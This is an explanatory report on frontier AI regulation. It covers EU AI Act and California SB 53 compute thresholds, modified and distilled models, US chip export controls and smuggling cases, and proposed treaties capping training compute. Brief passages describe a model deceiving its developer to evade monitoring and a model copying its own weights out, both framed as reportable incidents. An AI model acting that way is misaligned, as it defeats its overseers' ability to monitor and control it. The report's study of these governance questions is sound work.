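When a regulator approves a model, it isn't obvious which modified versions the approval covers. If any change to the weights makes a new model, a developer could escape a ban by altering a single number, and would lose an approval with every minor update. If every version derived from the original counts as the same model, the ban holds, but the approval also covers a version whose safety training somebody has removed.

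A threshold based on the compute used for the modification is clearer, but it misses changes that remove safeguards with little compute. Williams and colleagues would prefer to regulate modifiers only if they are likely to have raised the risk to an unacceptable level, and only if rules for them would meaningfully reduce it. This test addresses risk more directly, though a small firm may not know that it has made a model more dangerous. They therefore suggest combining specific criteria, such as compute, with a general one about risk. Under EU law, a modified model can already count as a new one.

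Bans and approvals may need different rules for modified weights. A ban or recall should cover every modified version of the weights, or it would be too easy to evade. An approval should lapse as soon as a change seems likely to add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard. The Commerce Department made a similar distinction in June, perhaps unintentionally. Its first letter covered both of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had the same weights. Its second restored access for some users, but only to Mythos 5.

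Neither rule would deal with *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The rival's model gains some of the same abilities but has different weights. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill its models, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect them.

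## Duties keyed to training compute in EU and California law

Nobody can test a model until it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computation training will take, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The EU and California both use the amount of training computation to decide which developers must do extra safety work. They set different thresholds, and their regulators have very different powers over developers that don't comply.

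### The two tiers of the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task, and further duties on developers of the most advanced ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (mostly weights) on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, because it does only one kind of task. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

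The Act itself sets the compute threshold for the upper tier. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

The duties apply to the developer that puts the model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet, offering the file for download and building the model into a phone app all count as putting it on the market. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU.

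A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run, so the two weeks can begin before training starts. In the notice, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure.

A developer whose estimate of training compute falls below the threshold has to keep counting the compute it uses. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so calling an update a new version doesn't reset the total.

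### How to count the operations

The guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they actually reach. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it for 30 days, would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just enough to put a model in the upper tier.

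The other method starts from the model and works for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

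Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. The general rule is to include all computation that adds to the model's abilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to write all 100, unless the data is publicly available. If it merges two models, it adds their totals. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only its staff learned from, and the training of a "parent" model used for distillation.

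The exclusion for parent models could matter a lot. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate answers from it and train a small model on them. The small model would fall below the threshold even if it had picked up much of the large model's ability.

The estimate also has to be accurate only to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This margin matters mainly for models near the threshold.

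### Leaving the upper tier, or joining it from below

A developer over the compute threshold can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, that seriously undermines the presumption. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as evidence, because it sees them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. The upper-tier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

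This argument should become easier to win for mid-range models, because the Commission says that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" changes as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders in 2023 and well behind them now. But each developer has to make its own case, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

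The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The criteria include tests of the model's abilities, its number of users and its access to tools, according to a European Commission Q&A. The extra duties start when the developer learns of the decision, and after six months the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

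Designation is the obvious way to cover the small distilled model above, but it is slower than the presumption because someone first has to notice that the model is unusually capable.

### What developers have to do

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties as the law stood in July 2026. Article 53 applies to both tiers. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including how it trained and tested the model
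- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models don't need the representative or the two sets of documentation unless the model is in the upper tier.

Article 53 mostly requires paperwork, and a developer could comply with all of it while selling a dangerous model. The safety duties are in Article 55, which covers only the upper tier. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties last as long as the model is in use.

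Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code can show compliance by following it, and the Commission will focus on checking that they do. Others must show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

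The code is a stopgap until the EU has official technical standards. A developer that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply, a benefit that signing the code does not give.

### When a modifier takes on the duties

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become its "provider" in EU law, with a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP does.

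If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the upper tier, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, this fallback lowers the threshold from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 20. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask the developer for the number.

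The new provider of a modified lower-tier model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modified version is presumed to be in that tier too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

The Commission admits that few modifications meet the one-third test today. It chose the test partly because more modifications might meet it as companies use more compute to modify models. But a company could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the threshold, because the fine-tuning that Williams and colleagues describe needs so little compute. The Commission might still treat that company as a provider, since the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ states the threshold less cautiously,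 presenting one third as the dividing line.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission, through its AI Office, can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its annual sales.

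The AI Office says it will start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had been holding with developers for a year, and use the formal powers if these aren't enough. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model to file complaints about its developer. The Commission has also drafted detailed rules on how it will evaluate models and conduct cases that could end in a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

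### Whether the EU threshold has moved

The official text of Article 51 of the EU AI Act, updated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission does not appear to have changed it since. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself.

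In 2025, France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

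*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the forecast of tens more is right, the tier will soon be much larger than that. A fixed threshold covers more developers every year as training runs grow, even if nobody has decided that those developers need supervision. But raising the threshold could exclude some highly capable models, since compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

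### California's SB 53

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. According to the text in AGORA, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters because chips can do some AI work in whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations alone could miss. The total covers the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the statute gives no formula, margin of error or instructions on synthetic data.

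A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The $500 million revenue test for *large* frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A start-up controlled by a large technology company is therefore a large frontier developer from the start, but a minority investor's revenue normally doesn't count. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue grows from $100 million to $2 billion in a year stays in the lower tier until January.

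| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | No duty | Must write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to get in touch | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | No duty to report assessments | Must send the state summaries, normally every three months |
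| Critical safety incidents | Must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nor about compliance with the framework |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |

Nearly all of this concerns *catastrophic risk*, which is defined narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would not qualify.

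The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California's list of reportable incidents is also short. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if somebody is hurt or killed as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the EU, the AI Office expects reports of serious security breaches, including the theft of weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out, so it is more likely to learn of a theft before anyone has misused the weights.

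SB 53 also differs from EU law in how it treats companies that modify models, because it has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model has no duties as a frontier developer, however much the change matters.

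### Penalties and updates in California

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an amendment reduced the maximum from the original $10 million, which may be why published summaries disagree about the figure.

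The penalties section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company must still publish its reports and disclose incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue the smaller company and recover legal fees.

The penalties are modest even for a large developer. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that has just passed $500 million, though several violations would add up. The statute also gives California no power to stop a release or recall a model, whereas the Commission can do both in serious cases.

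California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's because only the legislature can change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

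### What changed from SB 1047, and other states

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety and security measures in place before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines.

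The earlier bill would also have required a yearly audit by an independent assessor, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 dropped all of this and kept mainly the duties to publish and report. It passed by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

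New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, the RAISE Act. It applied only to developers that spend at least $100 million on compute, so it could cover a start-up with no revenue. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which SB 53 does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that lowered the penalties and brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law.

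### Six cases under both laws

Three hypothetical models illustrate how differently the two laws classify developers. Each model generates text, is available in both Europe and California, and is its developer's only model. A small firm here has annual revenue of 40 million and a large firm 4 billion, in euros or dollars as each law requires, and neither has affiliates.

| Training compute | Firm | EU AI Act | Maximum EU fine | California SB 53 |
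| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^24 | Small | Lower tier | €15 million | No duties |
| 3 × 10^24 | Large | Lower tier | €120 million | No duties |
| 4 × 10^25 | Small | Upper tier | €15 million | No duties |
| 4 × 10^25 | Large | Upper tier | €120 million | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | Small | Upper tier | €15 million | Basic duties, with no civil penalty |
| 2 × 10^26 | Large | Upper tier | €120 million | All duties, with up to $1 million per violation |

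The laws differ most on the middle model. EU law requires its developer to carry out a full programme of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security, while California's law imposes no duties on the developer, even if it has revenue of $4 billion. In the EU, a firm's size affects the maximum fine but not the tier. In California, size matters only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

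The two EU tiers in the table are also only defaults. The Commission could designate the smallest model if it turned out to be unusually capable, and the developer of the middle one could argue that its model has fallen behind the leading ones. California has no procedure for either, so a developer there can be more certain of its status, but the state can't correct a mistake without a new law.

A small firm could train one of the largest models in the world, because investors can pay for the computing long before the firm has many customers. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 140 million chip-hours on chips running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that comes to roughly $280 million, seven times the small firm's annual revenue. Under California's revenue test, a start-up that raised this money could train the model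 without having to write a safety framework.

Neither law caps training compute, so the training is not illegal in any of the six cases. The Commission could have a model withdrawn because of the risk it posed, but not because of the number of operations used to train it. Both laws use a property of a model to determine which firms have duties, and those firms still decide how much compute to use.

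## The case for limiting chips and computing power

A government that wanted to cap training compute would have to check how much developers were using, and chips are the easiest thing to check. Chips are physical objects, so if customs officers seize 1,000 of them, the buyer has 1,000 fewer. Seizing a file of model weights would be less effective because the owner may have other copies.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version of this argument, which rests on four properties of computing power. Large AI projects are *detectable* because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Chips are *excludable*, meaning an owner or a government can keep people from using them, which is much harder with an algorithm once it has leaked. Computing power is *quantifiable* because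 an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed, but has no similar way to measure a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain for advanced chips is *concentrated* in a few companies.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC prints the chips' very fine circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. So a rule that binds three or four firms can affect nearly every advanced AI chip.

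Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and a trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability. But the compute supply chain could become less concentrated, partly because controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains.

### From operations to buildings

How detectable a training run is depends on how many chips it needs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. There are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days, so for a run of 10^26 operations:

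10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The table repeats this for the EU threshold and for two much lower ones in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. The power column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, half for the chip itself and half for the rest of the server, networking and cooling.

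| Training compute | Rule or proposal | H100s for 100 days | Cost of chips | Power | Size of facility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts | A large data centre |
| 10^25 | EU upper tier | 2,900 | $90 million | 4 megawatts | One hall of a data centre |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, banned above this | 290 | $9 million | 0.4 megawatts | A server room |
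| 10^22 | MIRI draft, monitored above this | 3 | $90,000 | 4 kilowatts | Part of one server |

Forty megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 33,000 American homes. The local power company would know about a facility that size, and an analyst with satellite photographs could probably find it. A 4-megawatt data center would look like thousands of others that store company emails and bank records. So a limit at California's threshold would be far easier to police from outside than one at the EU's.

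These numbers can change. A patient developer could use a third of the chips for 300 days, and each newer chip does more work. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability.

### Why running a model is harder to limit

Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. That is the work of about 1,400 H100s running for 100 days, whereas the finished model runs on a single H100.

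In total, running models takes more computation than training them, often many times more, because so many people use them. But the computation for running them is easy to spread out. During training, chips have to exchange updates to the weights constantly, so developers pack them close together with fast connections. Copies of a finished model that answer different customers don't need to communicate, so they can run in different buildings or countries. Engineers can also often compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware.

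Most commercial use of AI still happens in large data centres, where a cloud company can meter it. Chip limits are much weaker against a small group that has stolen weights, or downloaded open ones, and owns a few servers. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment can't be enough by themselves for the worst risks, since nobody can reliably find every computer running a given model.

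A government has reason to act before training, because once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, it has to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains.

### What each mechanism can detect

| Mechanism | What it can show or stop | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Sales to banned countries and companies | Resale, front companies and chips already abroad |
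| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and when it changes hands | What the chip is doing, and chips sold before the registry began |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it from elsewhere |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents a lot of computing power | Customers who use a front company or several clouds |
| Reports on large clusters | Where big groups of chips are, and their total speed | Small clusters, and owners who don't report |
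| Limits built into chips | Can block or slow a forbidden job | Older chips, and chips that somebody has tampered with |
| Treaty inspections | Whether a known site is training models or running them | Sites that inspectors don't know about |

Among proposed limits on chips, location checks are the most active topic in Congress. In the version based on "pings", a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The response time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip through optical fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong.

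A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another machine close to the server. Disconnecting the chip from the internet also defeats the check, although a long period without replies would be suspicious.

In customer checks like those at banks, a cloud company verifies who is renting a large amount of computing power. It can see how many chips they use and for how long, but it usually can't tell what they are training, since customers expect it not to read their data. A government learns even less about use from reports on clusters. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required American companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

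Only limits built into the chip could stop a job while it is running. Sastry and colleagues discuss restricting how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a small group. This would make large training runs impractically slow but still let each group run finished models. They also discuss requiring several parties, such as the developer and a regulator, to approve a large run before the chips will start it. Some of these ideas still need basic research. These limits would also do little about chips already in use, because their owners could refuse to install new software.

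### US chip controls at the end of 2026

Export controls are the only mechanism that a government already uses on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on exporting some chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. One condition, according to the text in the Federal Register, limits a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what it ships to US customers, so the cap rises with US shipments.

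The government tightened the controls again on 19 November, when a new rule took effect. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls like this.

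Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule avoids the legal problem with the June letter to Anthropic because it applies to the physical chips, including when a later owner resells them or changes their use.

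"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year, so a Chinese developer could stay just under the limit and still train a model close to the EU's upper tier.

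The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the part that controlled model weights.

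Congress may add to this within weeks. Chris McGuire expects three measures to pass by the end of the year (*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China by statute for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

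The Chip Security Act, which negotiators may add to the annual defence bill, would introduce location checks for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require these chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year to help verify whether somebody has diverted them. Both location pings and periodic audits would qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out that a company can move the evidence before inspectors arrive unless audits are random or come with very little notice.

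The chip industry has publicly questioned whether pings would work, but perhaps has fewer doubts in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

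### The smuggling record

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had got the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

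Huang gave no figure for how many, but the largest recent criminal case gives some idea of the scale. In March the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a story in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) based on an NBC report. At the 2025 price for H100s, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Complete servers cost more per chip, but even half that number would exceed the 29,000 needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The charges are allegations that the defendants may dispute.

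Senators asked most about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McGuire's timeline, which relies partly on reporting by the New York Times, begins in the autumn of 2023, when the Commerce Department banned sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days after that, in November, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

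Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then became its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent the money on AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

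Jensen Huang told the committee in a written statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia has introduced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

The Megaspeed case shows that an export control can depend as much on a company register as on the chips. The chips were large, expensive and easy to count, but this didn't help while regulators accepted the buyer's paperwork. A location check would not have caught chips that stayed in Southeast Asia but were used by a Chinese customer. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule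 addresses that problem, at least above its threshold.

None of this proves that the controls have failed. To judge that, we would need to know how many chips China obtained and how many it would have bought without controls. McGuire thinks the main purpose of the hearings should have been to find out how many it obtained.

### Treaties that would cap computing power

Several proposals would go much further than export controls. MIRI's draft is the strictest of the detailed ones. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

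The ban would cover training runs as large as some that have already happened. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, so the owner of a small cluster could easily pass it with no inspector present.

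Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would mainly need to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and factories would account for new chips. The coalition could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with direct action to disrupt a project.

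The thresholds are very uncertain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

The leading draft from 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is less strict about existing AI. Under its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, allowing rapid progress in the early 2030s and then pausing. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips at audited sites, using verification technology that would take one to two years to develop.

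The remaining 1.5% could still be a problem. If the world had 10 million H100-class chips, 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for five runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total. But those chips would be useful only if a few groups controlled them, and a project of that size would be hard to staff and power in secret.

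In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that many of the systems Plan A needs don't exist yet. Friedman also doubts that any such scheme can work without trust, as its supporters hope it will, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it doesn't give a country that pulls ahead a reason to stay in the treaty.

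Other proposals ask for less:

- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face extra requirements.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would allow a country to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.
- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on making AI more capable.

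Larsen and Dean would cap such research at 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% for such research and 19% for serving customers, and an independent auditor checks the figures. The company could keep all its chips but would have to use most of them for something else. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to negotiate something like Plan A.

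### Training spread over many sites

A developer might avoid all these thresholds by dividing one training run among many places. Dean Ball, who supports regulating whole companies, raises this problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. If cloud companies check only customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, developers can tell from the rule exactly how to avoid the check. They can split the run among three or four data centres and stay below the threshold at each.

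Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites have to keep billions of changing weights synchronised, and the time signals take to travel between them slows the training. Ball doubts that millions of home computers will ever train a frontier model together, and wasn't sure whether a run could be split among data centres with different owners. But nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from progress on distributed training, including large companies that can't get enough electricity in one place, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers under export controls.

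Regulators can respond by adding up computing power that is spread out. The November export rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as one system, even if they are far apart. A similar rule for customer checks could add up everything one customer rents, although cloud companies would have to share records and someone would have to identify the customers behind front companies.

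The difficulty of evasion also depends on the threshold. Under MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips, a developer would need about 1,800 secret clusters to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, even if splitting the work didn't slow it down. It would need only 19 for 10^24 operations. Lower thresholds are therefore easier to evade this way, but MIRI's draft needs a low one because it aims to stop progress well before superintelligence.

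That helps explain why the draft would restrict some research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of work that a treaty might ban because it would undermine verification. Such a ban would have serious drawbacks, because the same methods have ordinary uses and preventing people from publishing an algorithm is much harder than preventing them from buying 29,000 chips.

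### Privacy and state power

A government that monitors computing power could learn a lot about what people and companies do with it. Sastry and colleagues say the main risks of the approach include threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power. They would exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, so that nobody has to monitor laptops or game consoles. They also want technology that lets an inspector confirm one fact, such as the size of a training run, without seeing the data or the model.

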